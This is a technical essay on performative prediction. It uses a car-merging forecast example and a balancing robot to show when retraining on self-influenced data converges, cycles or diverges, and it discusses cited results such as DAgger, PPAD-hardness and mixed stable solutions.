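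A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the residual in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding these stationary solutions is PPAD-complete for non-convex losses. This means the task is among the hardest in PPAD, a class of problems that always have solutions but have no known fast general method. Computing a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, is also among the hardest. The proof concerns worst cases, so the problem could be much easier for a particular driving system.

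## What happens when the feedback is strong

Suppose the merging car's planner has only two manoeuvres. If the module forecasts at least 10 m/s for the approaching car, the planner accelerates hard into the gap, and the other driver slows to 8 m/s. If the forecast is lower, the planner merges gently, and the other driver continues at 12 m/s. If engineers start with a module that forecasts 12 m/s, they record cars travelling at 8 m/s and retrain the module to forecast that speed. They then record cars travelling at 12 m/s, so with each retraining the forecast alternates between 12 and 8 m/s forever.

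No forecast is stable here, because any forecast of 10 or more is too high and any lower one is too low. The example has the same structure as the threshold example of Perdomo and colleagues, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0. There is still an optimal forecast, which is the threshold value of 10. Its error is 2 m/s, and every other forecast has a larger error.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable module exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the distribution map has a finite sensitivity, and the parameters stay within a closed and bounded set. A jump in the response makes the sensitivity infinite. (A mixed stable solution, which is a probability distribution over module versions, can exist even then.)

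Real planners may behave more smoothly on average. If the planner also considers the length of the gap, which varies from merge to merge, a slightly higher forecast triggers the hard manoeuvre in only a few more merges. Suppose the mean speed falls steadily from 12 to 8 m/s as the forecast rises from 9.5 to 10.5. A forecast of 10 is now performatively stable, but the retraining gain there is −4, so a deviation of 0.1 m/s grows to 0.4 and then to 1.6. After that, the forecasts alternate between 8 and 12 again.

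The direction of the jump also affects which forecasts are stable. If the planner waits when the forecast is high, the other driver might go at 12 m/s when the forecast is at least 10 m/s and at 8 m/s when it is lower. Forecasts of 8 and 12 m/s are then both stable.

### Cycles and runaway forecasts

Both patterns also occur when the driver's response is linear. Suppose the engineers limit forecasts to between 0 and 15 m/s, and the other cars stop when the formula for the mean speed gives a negative value.

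Suppose the mean speed is 10 − 1.2θ, which makes forecasts strongly self-defeating. The stable forecast is 10/2.2, or about 4.55 m/s. A forecast of 10 m/s makes the other cars stop, so the next forecast is 0. With a forecast of 0, the cars average 10 m/s, so the next forecast is 10 again. Each new version fits the latest recordings perfectly, including held-out ones, but is wrong by 10 m/s once deployed.

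Starting near the stable forecast of 4.55 m/s only delays the cycle. From 5 m/s, the forecasts go to 4, 5.2, 3.76 and so on, each 1.2 times as far from 4.55 as the one before, and they reach 0 in the thirteenth round. At a gain of exactly −1, the swings stay the same size. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* gives an example in which retraining replaces x with −x, so the result alternates forever between the starting point and its negative.

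Now let the mean speed be −1 + 1.2θ, so that forecasts are strongly self-fulfilling. There are three stable forecasts:

- At 0, the other cars stop, as forecast.
- At 5, the cars average 5 m/s.
- At 15, the cars average 17 m/s, and 15 is the closest forecast that the limits allow.

Retraining moves any starting forecast below 5 to 0 and any above 5 to 15. A forecast of 6 is 0.2 m/s too low when the engineers first deploy it. After thirteen rounds of retraining, the forecast is 15 and is 2 m/s too low. Without the limits, it would keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for the outcome 1 + εθ, retraining diverges to plus or minus infinity when ε is above 1, unless it starts exactly at the stable point.

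Two fleets with the same software could therefore end up driving in opposite ways, and further retraining would not change how either one drives. A fleet that started at 4 would always pull out, because its module correctly predicts that the other cars will stop, while one that started at 6 would always wait.

### How the starting point decides the outcome

The region of attraction of a stable module is the set of starting points from which retraining reaches it. In the self-fulfilling example, the regions for 0 and 15 lie on either side of 5. *Which Echo Chamber?* (Dong and Ratliff) gives conditions that identify part of such a region for modules with many parameters when engineers retrain in small gradient steps.

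These retraining steps leave out the part of the performative risk's gradient that comes from the change in the data. Dong and Ratliff treat the missing part as a disturbance to gradient descent on the performative risk. Without the disturbance, the process cannot leave a valley of the risk. If the disturbance is weak enough, retraining that starts in the valley also ends up near the lowest point and stays there.

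The self-fulfilling merging example violates this condition. A forecast of 5 is a local minimum of the performative risk, since the module makes no systematic error there. But near 5, the part of the gradient that retraining ignores is 1.2 times as large as the part it follows and has the opposite sign. Retraining therefore moves the forecast away from 5 and increases the performative risk.

Dong and Ratliff also simulate a company that hires with a classifier. Applicants come from two groups whose productivity is the same on average. If members of one group make up less than 30% of those hired, fewer of them apply in the next round; otherwise more apply, until they make up half of the applicants. One run starts with a classifier that favours this group, and another starts with a classifier that disfavours it. After 300 rounds, both classifiers ignore group membership, but the group's share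 of applicants has dwindled in the run that started with the unfavourable classifier.

Very similar modules can thus produce very different data when the environment depends on its own past. Dong and Ratliff note that their applicant pool has this kind of memory, which the basic distribution map lacks. Something similar might happen on roads if drivers learned to avoid a junction where automated cars merge aggressively, and kept avoiding it after the cars stopped doing so.

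### Moving only part of the way

Engineers can try to tame strong feedback by moving only a fraction λ of the way from the current module to the new fit, G(θ):

θ_{t+1} = (1 − λ)θ_t + λG(θ_t), with 0 < λ ≤ 1.

In the merging example with the loss ½(y − θ)², this is one step of repeated gradient descent with step size λ. The gain is therefore 1 − λ(1 − q) instead of q, as long as the forecasts stay away from their limits. For q = −1.2 the gain is 1 − 2.2λ, and its size is below 1 for any λ below 0.91. With λ = 0.5 and a start at 10, the forecasts are 10, 5, 4.5, 4.55, and they no longer cycle.

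For q = 1.2 the gain is 1 + 0.2λ, which exceeds 1 however small λ is, so smaller steps only slow the drift. With λ = 0.1, a forecast that starts at 6 m/s takes 82 rounds to pass 10 m/s, compared with nine at λ = 1. In the self-defeating example, a shorter step helps because the new fit lies in the direction of the stable forecast but overshoots it. In the self-fulfilling example, the new fit lies on the same side of 5 m/s as the current forecast but further away, so every step towards it moves the forecast further from 5 m/s.

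With many parameters and a linear response, G(θ) = s + Bθ for some matrix B. Retraining then converges for small enough λ if every eigenvalue of B has a real part below 1, but one strongly self-fulfilling direction is enough to prevent convergence.

Averaging a neural network's old and new weights does not necessarily average its predictions. With squared error, engineers can instead train the network on targets equal to (1 − λ) times the old prediction plus λ times the recorded outcome.

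Partial updates can also hide an oscillation. In the example with two manoeuvres, when λ = 0.1, the forecast moves only between about 9.9 and 10.1 m/s. The module seems almost settled, but the planner still changes its manoeuvre after every round, and the other cars' speed still alternates between 8 and 12 m/s.

### How hard it is to find a stable module

When there is a single continuous response, the engineers can look for a stable module by bisection instead of retraining. They deploy the forecast in the middle of the range, see whether the cars drive faster or slower than forecast, and repeat with the half that must contain a stable forecast. Eight deployments narrow a range of 15 m/s to 0.06 m/s, whatever the gain.

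Bisection does not extend to many parameters, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that no general replacement is likely to be fast. Its result concerns approximately stable modules. For a convex loss, calling a module τ-stable means here that no other allowed module can beat it by more than τ on the data it produces. (The exact definition uses the gradient and implies this.)

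The measure of difficulty is again the class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. It contains the problems that can be translated into a search through an enormous network of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one street in and one street out. Given a junction with a street out but none in, the task is to find another junction with only one street. One must exist, because a driver who follows the streets can never return to an earlier junction and eventually runs out of new ones. But the drive may take exponentially long, and nobody knows a fast method that always works. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

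The theorem holds for a very simple setting: the loss is ½‖θ − z‖², the data move linearly with the parameters, and each parameter lies between 0 and 1. This is the merging example with many dimensions. Finding a τ-stable module is PPAD-hard once the bound on the gain, εβ/γ, may be as large as 1 + τ/0.0147. For τ = 0.001 that is about 1.07. The known results for different bounds on the gain are as follows, with d the number of parameters:

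| Bound on the gain, εβ/γ | Known result |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining converges, but slowly if the bound is close to 1 |
| At most 1 | The ellipsoid method finds a τ-stable module in time polynomial in d and log(1/τ) |
| Up to 1 plus a constant times τ⁴ | The same holds |
| Up to 1 plus a small constant times τ | An algorithm published by Diakonikolas in 2025 takes time polynomial in 1/τ |
| Up to 1 + τ/0.0147 | The problem is PPAD-hard |

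The ellipsoid method encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid and cuts away part of it after each query. Although the method is polynomial, it may be impractical, because each query is a deployment and the number of queries grows with the number of parameters.

The proof uses a construction that resembles a partial update. It starts with a map T whose fixed points are hard to find and builds an environment in which retraining turns θ into (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ). This update has the same fixed points as T. If T changes by at most L per unit change in θ, the gain is at most 1 + λL, so a small λ brings the gain as close to 1 as desired. But a small λ also makes every module look nearly stable, because retraining hardly moves it, so the tolerance τ must shrink with λ for the problem to remain hard. The theorem for linear shifts uses the same scaling.

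A related result holds without any conjecture about PPAD: if engineers can learn about the environment only by deploying a module and fitting a new one, the number of deployments they need grows exponentially with d in the worst case. The proof uses non-linear responses. If the response is linear, d + 1 well-chosen deployments with unlimited data reveal it completely, and the remaining difficulty is computational.

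The theorem makes it unlikely that any fast procedure works for every loop whose gain may slightly exceed 1, but the problem may still be easy for a given vehicle. The theorem concerns the worst cases in a family of problems with a growing number of parameters, and the responses in those cases are built to encode a hard search. The bound εβ/γ also ignores the sign of the feedback. It is 1.2 in both merging examples, yet partial updates find the stable forecast easily when the feedback is self-defeating.

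### A part of the outcome that does not react

Hardt gets convergence under strong feedback by assuming more about the environment. As before, the mean outcome for input x is s(x) + q·f(x), where f is the deployed predictor and s(x) is the stable signal, the part that does not react to it. The engineers add a penalty r·f(x)² to the squared error. Each round of retraining then gives

f_{t+1}(x) = [s(x) + q·f_t(x)]/(1 + r).

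This converges from every starting point if and only if |q| < 1 + r, and the limit is s(x)/(1 + r − q). So a large enough penalty makes retraining converge, however strong the feedback is. The earlier conditions on input shifts still apply.

The penalty again biases the forecast. With a mean speed of 10 − 1.2θ and r = 1, the forecast settles at 3.1 m/s, while the cars average 6.25 m/s. Hardt shows that multiplying the limit by (1 + r − q)/(1 − q) removes this bias. Here that gives 4.55 m/s, the stable forecast without the penalty.

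With a mean speed of −1 + 1.2θ, the correction is more drastic. If forecasts can take any value, penalized retraining settles at −1.25 m/s, and multiplying by the correction factor of −4 gives the stable forecast of 5 m/s. When q exceeds 1, the stable forecast has the opposite sign to the stable signal, so the penalized forecast is not a scaled-down version of the stable forecast. If forecasts must lie between 0 and 15, penalized retraining converges to 0 from every starting point, and the stable forecasts at 5 and 15 no longer exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* calls extra regularization potentially "destructive" because it can remove the meaningful stable points in this way.

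The correction requires knowing q, which Hardt recovers from two rounds of retraining:

q = (1 + r)(θ_{t+2} − θ_{t+1})/(θ_{t+1} − θ_t).

Without a penalty, the forecasts 6, 6.2 and 6.44 give q = 0.24/0.2 = 1.2 and a stable forecast of 5. The engineers can deploy that forecast directly, but they must then stop retraining, because retraining would amplify any small error. The formula assumes exact averages and an environment that does not drift between rounds. An average over 100 cars is too noisy, because its typical error of 0.2 m/s is as large as the first difference. Reducing the error to 0.02 m/s takes 10,000 cars per round.

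Engineers can also rescale the predictor to a fixed overall size after each round. This normalization suits modules whose users need only relative values, such as a ranking. Write the stable signal as α times a function of size 1, and let φ_t be the angle between the deployed predictor and that function. For any q ≥ 0 and α > 0, Hardt proves that

tan(φ_{t+1}/2) ≤ [q/(α + q)]·tan(φ_t/2),

unless the first predictor is exactly opposite to the signal. If the model's influence is nine times as strong as the signal, the factor is 0.9, and an angle of 90 degrees falls below 10 degrees within 24 rounds. For a merging planner this is of little use, because it needs a speed in metres per second. A module that only ranks nearby vehicles by how soon they need attention could use it.

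Even the relative values can be misleading if the strength of the feedback varies. Suppose the motorway has s = 20 and q = 0, and a junction has s = 10 and q = 0.5. The stable forecast is 20 m/s in both places, but penalized retraining with r = 1 gives 10 m/s on the motorway and 6.7 m/s at the junction.

Hardt extends the same recursion to cross-entropy loss when the feedback acts linearly on the log-odds of the outcome. This version could suit a module that forecasts whether another driver will yield. He reports no experiments, so it is unclear how closely real responses follow these formulas.

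### Why limits on the parameters matter

The hardness theorem and Hardt's convergence results both cover squared loss with a linear response, but they are compatible because predictions in Hardt's setting can take any value. A stable predictor then solves the linear equation f = s + Bf. With finitely many parameters, standard methods solve such equations quickly, however strong the feedback.

When the parameters have limits, finding a stable module becomes a search. Each parameter may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or somewhere between. Once the engineers know which, the rest is again a set of linear equations, but d parameters allow 3^d combinations. The self-fulfilling merging example has one parameter and three stable forecasts, 0, 5 and 15, one for each combination. With 20 parameters there are about 3.5 billion combinations. The problem is also hard when the parameters must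 lie within a ball instead of box-shaped limits, although the proof then requires an exponentially small tolerance.

The two results also assume different patterns of feedback, and the hard cases have neither. In Hardt's basic model, the prediction for one input affects only the outcome for that input. Hardt also allows predictions to affect each other's outcomes, but then the penalty must outweigh the feedback as a whole. For normalization, the feedback must leave the direction of the stable signal unchanged and must not be too strong in other directions.

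A large enough penalty also brings the bound on the gain below 1, where the hardness theorem no longer applies. Retraining then quickly finds a module that is stable for the penalized loss. But once the limits interfere, Hardt's correction does not guarantee a stable module for the original loss. In the self-fulfilling merging example with limits, the correction multiplies the penalized forecast of 0 by −4, which leaves it at 0. A forecast of 0 happens to be stable without the penalty too, but the correction cannot recover the stable forecast of 5.

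## Retraining on all the data gathered so far

In every example so far, the engineers fitted each new module only to the latest recordings. Robotics teams often keep the old recordings and fit the next module to everything they have. In the merging example, fitting to all the recordings changes which loops settle and how quickly.

Suppose the engineers record the same number of cars in each round. The forecast that best fits all the recordings is then the average of the mean speeds from every round so far. A new round moves an average over t rounds by only 1/t of the difference between the new value and the old average, so

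θ_{t+1} = θ_t + (1/t)·(10 + qθ_t − θ_t).

Retraining on all the data gathered so far is a partial update whose step λ shrinks as 1/t. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by 1 − (1 − q)/t, and over many rounds the distance falls in proportion to t^−(1−q). The forecast therefore converges for every q below 1, however negative.

When the mean speed was 10 − 1.2θ, retraining on only the latest data made the forecasts alternate between 10 and 0 m/s forever. If the engineers keep all the data, the first five forecasts are 10, 0, 5, 4.67 and 4.6 m/s, and later ones approach the stable value of 4.55 m/s.

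The drawback is slower convergence when forecasts are self-fulfilling. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10^{1/(1−q)} times as many rounds, which is 100 times for q = 0.5 and ten billion times for q = 0.9. Retraining on the latest data alone takes only 4 and 22 more rounds, respectively. Old recordings also slow the response to outside changes. If q = 0.5 and a new road layout shifts the stable forecast after 100 rounds, about 71% of the resulting error remains after another 100 rounds.

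When q is above 1, the forecast still drifts away, but so slowly that it can look settled. With a mean speed of −1 + 1.2θ and a first forecast of 6 m/s, the forecast after 100 rounds is 7.74 m/s and the cars average 8.29 m/s. The next retraining raises the forecast by only 0.005 m/s. Engineers who check only how much the module changes between versions would conclude that it is stable, although its forecast is 0.55 m/s too low on the newest data.

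### How many old datasets to keep

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, study methods between retraining on all past data and retraining on only the latest round. These methods fit each module to a weighted combination of past datasets, with weights that add up to 1. Using such a combination doesn't change which modules are stable.

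In the merging example, averaging the latest n rounds makes retraining converge whenever q lies between −n and 1. The table shows how many retrainings it takes for the forecast to stay within 0.1 m/s of its stable value.

| Data used for each fit | Mean speed 10 − 1.2θ, first forecast 10 | Mean speed 10 + 0.5θ, first forecast 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round | Never | 6 |
| Latest two rounds | 15 | 8 |
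| All rounds | 4 | About 510 |

As with partial updates, old data help when forecasts are self-defeating and hold the forecast back when they are self-fulfilling.

The general theorem for two datasets gives a weaker guarantee than this example suggests. It uses the setting of Mofakhami and colleagues, where the data respond to a network's predictions and the χ² divergence measures the response. In that setting, the convergence guarantee for retraining on only the latest dataset requires √ε·M/γ to be below 1. Averaging the latest two datasets raises this limit to 2/√3, or about 1.155, provided that different deployments produce similar mixes of inputs. Khorsandi and colleagues also prove convergence for longer windows, but their best limit is for two datasets.

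They also show that, under the original assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, there are problems where no combination of past datasets shrinks the distance from stability faster than (εβ/2γ)^t. Retraining on only the latest data achieves (εβ/γ)^t, so in the worst case old data can at best halve the factor that multiplies the distance each round.

The simulation uses the credit records and rejection rule from Mofakhami and colleagues. It measures how much a model's loss changes once applicants have reacted to the model. Training on two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change, especially in the early rounds. Adding more datasets reduced it further, but by less each time, while computing time and memory grew in proportion to the number of datasets.

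The same paper removes the constant C, which was likely to be large for perception networks, from the convergence condition for retraining on the latest data. The new condition instead averages the networks' differences over the data from a deployed network. The practical difficulty remains, because ε must still be large if a disagreement between networks on a few rare images changes the recordings.

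### DAgger

Roboticists faced the problem of learners influencing their own data a decade before the term "performative prediction" existed. In imitation learning, a policy (a rule that turns observations into actions) learns to copy an expert. The simplest method is to train the policy on recordings of the expert at work. But once the policy makes a mistake, it may reach states the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make further mistakes.

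Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that if the policy errs with probability e on the expert's states, its total loss over a run of T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²e, when the loss at each step is at most 1. With T = 100 and e = 0.001, the extra loss can reach 10, even though the policy would make an average of only 0.1 errors per run on the states the expert visits.

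Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the engineers train a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The current policy runs, and the engineers record the states it visits. In some versions the expert takes over at random steps, less often in later rounds.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action he or she would have taken.
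4. The engineers add the labelled states to all earlier data and train the next policy on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, they keep the policy that performs best in validation.

DAgger's problem is easier than the merging problem because the expert's action in a given state does not depend on which policy reached that state, so only the distribution of inputs shifts. In the merging example, the label is the other driver's actual speed, which is affected by the forecast.

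Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A linear controller steered the kart using a small version of the screen image. Training on more laps by the human expert did not help, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of new data per round, the controller no longer fell off.

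Two other experiments in the DAgger paper compare keeping all the data with replacing it each round. In one setting of another method, SEARN, each round discards the old policy and trains a new one on the states that the old one visited. This was unstable in a Super Mario game, where the policy's actions determine nearly everything it sees next. It did about as well as DAgger on handwriting recognition, where the only feedback was that each predicted letter helped to predict the next. These results would be expected if strong feedback makes retraining on only the latest data unstable, but the experiments did not measure the strength of the feedback.

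### What a small regret proves

The guarantee for DAgger comes from online learning, which studies algorithms that choose a new version in each round and only then learn the loss for that round. **Regret** is the total loss of the chosen versions minus the total loss of the best single version in hindsight. In the notation for modules, the average regret after N rounds is

(1/N)·Σ PR(θ_i) − min over φ of (1/N)·Σ DPR(θ_i, φ),

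where the sums run over all N rounds. A **no-regret** algorithm makes this average go to zero for every sequence of losses, including losses that someone picks after seeing each choice. Fitting each version to all the past data is an algorithm called **follow-the-leader**, because it always picks the version that would have done best so far. For strongly convex losses, its average regret falls roughly as log(N)/N.

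Suppose a single policy could imitate the expert with an average loss of 0.01 on all the states recorded over N rounds. If the average regret is 0.002, the policies that ran had an average loss of at most 0.012, with each policy measured on the states it visited. The best policy does at least as well as the average, so at least one has a loss of at most 0.012 on its own states. This is a bound on performative risk, a bound that held-out data from the expert could not give.

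DAgger needs roughly in proportion to T rounds to make the regret negligible. The best policy it has produced by then has an extra cost over a run of at most about uT times the average loss of the best policy in hindsight, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover quickly from any mistake, u stays small and the extra cost grows with T instead of T².

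The bound is weak if no single policy fits all the recorded states well. It also doesn't identify which policy in the sequence is the good one. Finding it requires testing each policy on its own fresh data, so practitioners often use the last one.

### When the last policy gets worse

*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) shows that the last policy can be the worst one to choose, even though it is trained on the most data. Value aggregation generalizes DAgger. It scores an action by how much it raises the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, instead of by whether it matches the expert's action.

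The paper's example has two steps. The state starts at 0, and the first action x moves it to 10x. The second action should equal the new state, but the policy must use the same x for both steps, so only x = 0 is perfect. If training starts at x = 1, the expert's advice for the second step is 10, so the next policy is 10. The advice is then 100, and the policy becomes the average of 10 and 100, which is 55. The advice after that is 550, which brings the average to 220. This is the running average from the merging example, with q = 10 and no stable signal.

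Whether the last policy converges depends on a stability constant, S, the ratio of two numbers:

- The numerator is the most that the gradient of the average loss can change per unit change in the parameters of the policy that collects the data.
- The denominator is the curvature of the average loss.

Cheng and Boots prove that the sequence converges if S is below 1. The last policy's excess loss then falls at least as fast as N^(−2(1−S)), and no better rate holds in general.

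Two years later, Perdomo and colleagues published the bound εβ/γ on the retraining gain. Under their assumptions, the numerator of S is at most εβ and the denominator is at least γ, so S is never larger than their bound. S can be smaller because it measures the effect on the average gradient directly instead of multiplying two worst cases.

Like εβ/γ, S does not depend on the sign of the feedback. If the mean speed is 10 − 1.2θ, S is 1.2, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence, but the running average still converges. Keeping all the data therefore stabilizes self-defeating forecasts, but the general guarantee still does not cover constants above 1.

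With a fixed number of samples m per round, the last policy also has an error of order 1/m, regardless of the number of rounds. Collecting more samples in each successive round removes this error.

Cheng and Boots analyse two ways to bring S below 1. One is to let the expert control some randomly chosen steps during data collection. For S = 1.2 and runs of 100 steps, the expert would have to control about 98% of the steps to meet their condition. The other is to give extra weight to states from the expert's own runs. In imitation learning, this reduces accuracy only slightly if one policy can fit both sets of states, because the labels are right in both.

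Such anchoring causes larger forecast errors when outcomes react to the module. Suppose that half of the data for each fit come from human-driven merges, where the other cars averaged 8 m/s, and half come from the latest round, where they averaged 10 − 1.2θ m/s in response to a forecast of θ. Retraining settles at a forecast of 5.6 m/s, but the cars that encounter the module then average only 3.25 m/s.

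### Mixed stable solutions

In the example with two manoeuvres, the other cars drive at 8 m/s when the forecast is at least 10 m/s and at 12 m/s when it is lower. If the engineers keep all the data and start with a forecast of 12 m/s, the successive forecasts are 12, 8, 10, 9.33, 10, 9.6, 10 and so on. The forecasts approach 10 m/s, but the cars keep alternating between 8 and 12 m/s.

The deployed versions are collectively stable in a sense, although none is stable on its own. Across all rounds, half of the recorded cars drive at 8 m/s and half at 12 m/s. The best single forecast for those data is 10 m/s, with a squared error of 4, and the deployed versions do almost as well on average.

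*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* turns this observation into a general theorem. A **mixed stable solution** is a probability distribution μ over module versions such that no single version does better on the data the mixture produces. It is τ-stable if

E[PR(θ)] ≤ min over φ of E[DPR(θ, φ)] + τ, with θ drawn from μ.

The theorem applies to any deterministic no-regret algorithm. The algorithm deploys versions θ_1 to θ_T, and μ is a uniformly random choice among them. If the algorithm observes the whole distribution in each round, the theorem follows directly because the amount by which μ falls short of stability equals the average regret.

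With finite data, suppose that each round supplies one data point z_t. The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary fixed version φ:

1. On the observed points, the deployed versions lose to φ by at most the average regret, since the algorithm's guarantee holds for every sequence of losses.
2. The observed loss in a round may differ from the expected loss by chance. But the algorithm fixes θ_t before z_t is drawn from D(θ_t), so given everything that happened before, these differences average to zero.
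3. In expectation, the mixture therefore loses to φ by at most the average regret.

The argument doesn't restrict how D depends on θ. A no-regret algorithm can already handle an opponent that reacts to each module, as the environment does here, so the environment's response may be discontinuous or arbitrarily strong. This approach also avoids the PPAD-hardness of finding a single stable module.

For follow-the-leader, with a γ-strongly convex loss whose gradient never exceeds G in size, the finite-sample corollary gives

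τ ≤ G²·(1 + log T)/(2γT), on average over the draws.

This formula does not depend on the dimension of the data, whereas the original bound for repeated retraining grew exponentially with it. In the merging example with the loss ½(y − θ)² and speeds between 0 and 15 m/s, G is 15 and γ is 1. By this formula, reaching τ = 0.1 takes about 12,000 rounds, with a new forecast after every merge. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* reduces the count to roughly d·log(1/τ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters, by repeatedly cutting away part of the parameter space. It also proves that, for high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case. A network with a million weights would still need more than a million deployments with this method.

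The remaining assumptions concern the loss, which these corollaries require to be convex in the parameters. This rules out training the weights of a neural network in the usual way. Gradient descent is also a no-regret algorithm, and τ falls as 1/√T when the loss is convex but not strongly convex.

A related theorem covers environments with memory, such as roads where drivers have learned to avoid a junction. It guarantees that no fixed version would have had a lower average loss on the data that actually arose. Drawing versions at random later could produce a different history with different data, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

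### Which version the guarantee covers

Engineers test and approve a specific version of a module, but the theorem covers a random choice among all the versions deployed during training. In the example with two manoeuvres, if they ship the latest version, which forecasts 10 m/s, the planner always accelerates hard and the other cars always drive at 8 m/s. A forecast of 8 m/s would fit the new data perfectly, so the shipped module is far from stable, even though the mixture it came from is nearly stable.

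They could instead run the mixture, for instance by installing a randomly drawn version on each car in a fleet. The definition then requires other drivers to respond to the version they actually meet. If drivers learn what to expect from the fleet as a whole, the data from one version depend on the others, and the basic guarantee no longer applies.

A uniform mixture also includes the earliest versions. With a mean speed of 10 − 1.2θ, the first two forecasts were 10 and 0, and each was wrong by 10 m/s. In a fleet of 100 cars, each running a different one of the first 100 versions, two cars would make these errors at every merge. The average regret over the 100 versions is only about 1.5 (m/s)², nearly all of it from those two, but the two cars matter more than the average for a safety assessment.

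Switching randomly between policies can also cause problems. Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with SMILe, an earlier method that draws from a mixture of policies at every step. After 20 rounds, SMILe's kart still fell off the track about twice per lap, which they attribute partly to the random choices. Drawing one version for a whole drive avoids this switching, but the version drawn can still be a bad one.

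Sometimes the engineers can replace the mixture with a single module. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* proves that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters in the mixture gives a stable module. The proof requires a slightly stronger form of mixed stability, which the paper's algorithm provides. The example with two manoeuvres does not meet the condition on εβ/γ, and its average forecast of about 10 is not stable. The known way to get one certifiable module from a mixture therefore requires weak feedback. Ordinary retraining already converges under the same condition, except when εβ/γ is exactly 1.

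Even a perfectly stable mixture may predict badly. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) had earlier used online learning to find randomized stable predictors for cases where only the outcomes react. He also proved that such a predictor can have the highest performative risk of any candidate. For example, suppose another driver yields with exactly the probability the module forecasts. A forecast of 1/2 is then stable and correct on average, but its expected squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast, while a forecast of 0 or 1 would always come true.

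## How a controller turns module errors into new inputs

The merging example summarizes the whole fast loop in one number, q. When a perception module feeds a simple controller, engineers can calculate the equivalent number from the dynamics.

Suppose a two-wheeled robot has to balance upright. A camera module estimates how far it leans, and a controller drives the wheels to bring the lean back to zero. If x is the lean in degrees at one time step, the lean at the next step is

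x′ = ax + bu + w.

Here u is the controller's command, b is the effect of the command on the lean, and w is a random disturbance that averages zero. The number a describes the robot without control. If a = 1.1, any lean grows by 10% per step and the robot falls over. If a = 0.9, perhaps because of a heavy weight below the axle, the robot rights itself. The module's estimate is x + e, where e is its error, and the controller applies u = −k(x + e). This gives

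x′ = (a − bk)x − bk·e + w.

Closed-loop stability requires a − bk to lie between −1 and 1. If the error is a constant bias, the lean then settles around the mean

−bk·e/(1 − a + bk).

| a | bk | a − bk | Shift in mean lean per degree of bias | Steps until 99% of the shift has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 13 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 21 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 44 |
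| 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 3 | 90 |

In the last row, a module that overestimates every lean by 1 degree makes the robot lean 3 degrees the other way on average, and the camera records its images from around that angle. The shift grows without limit as a − bk approaches 1, so the module has more influence on its own data when the loop is close to instability.

A constant bias moves the whole distribution of leans without changing its shape, so the earth mover's distance between the leans under two biases is the loop's factor in the table times the difference between the biases. If the bias is the module's only parameter and the lean is the only data, this factor is the sensitivity ε. If changing a camera network's weights changes only its bias, ε is at most the change in the bias per unit change in the weights, times the loop's factor, times the change in the recorded data per degree of lean.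 Engineers who know the dynamics can calculate the loop's factor before deploying anything.

The effect of stronger control depends on a. For the unstable robot, raising bk from 0.15 to 1.1 lowers the factor from 3 to 1.1. For the robot with a = 0.9, raising bk from 0.05 to 0.2 doubles the factor from 0.33 to 0.67. When a = 1, the factor is 1 for every control gain. A car's position in its lane behaves roughly like the a = 1 case, so if a network estimates that the car is 20 cm further left than it is, the car eventually ends up 20 cm too far right.

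Strong control also passes more of the module's noise into the robot's lean. If the module's errors are independent from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the unstable robot's lean varies by 0.46 degrees at bk = 0.2 and by 1.1 degrees at bk = 1.1.

### When the shift in inputs is harmless

A large shift in the images does not necessarily change the retrained module. Suppose that a motion-capture system supplies the true lean y for each image z, up to some measurement noise. Write y = g(z) + noise, where the noise averages zero for every image and deployment changes neither g nor the noise. Under squared loss, the decoupled risk is

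DPR(θ, φ) = E[(f_φ(z) − g(z))²] + E[noise²], with z drawn from D(θ).

Only the first term depends on the new module φ. If the model family contains g, then g makes this term zero on every distribution. It is the only best fit if every other function in the family differs from g on images that occur in the data. Retraining then returns g after one round, whichever module the engineers deployed before. The retraining gain is therefore zero, however much the loop amplifies a bias.

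Hardt's result for rich model families covers the case where the family contains every possible g, but a small family is enough if it contains the right g.

### When the model family is too small

Now suppose that the network underestimates every lean by 30% and that the engineers retrain only a constant offset θ, which they add to its output. The estimate is 0.7x + θ. The robot also carries an uneven load that adds 0.1 degrees of lean per step. With bk = 0.2, the mean lean is

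(0.1 − 0.2θ)/(1.14 − a).

The offset that best fits the recordings is 0.3 times their mean lean, so the retraining gain is −0.06/(1.14 − a). The gain is −0.25 for a = 0.9 and −0.43 for a = 1, but −1.5 for a = 1.1.

For the unstable robot, retraining therefore diverges. If the first offset is 0, the mean lean in successive deployments is 2.5, −1.25, 4.4 and −4.1 degrees. The fast loop is stable within each deployment, because the lean returns to its mean at 4% per step, but each retraining shifts the mean by more than the last.

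If the engineers retrain both the scale and the offset, the family contains the true relation, and one round with enough data corrects the module on all three robots.

### Thin coverage

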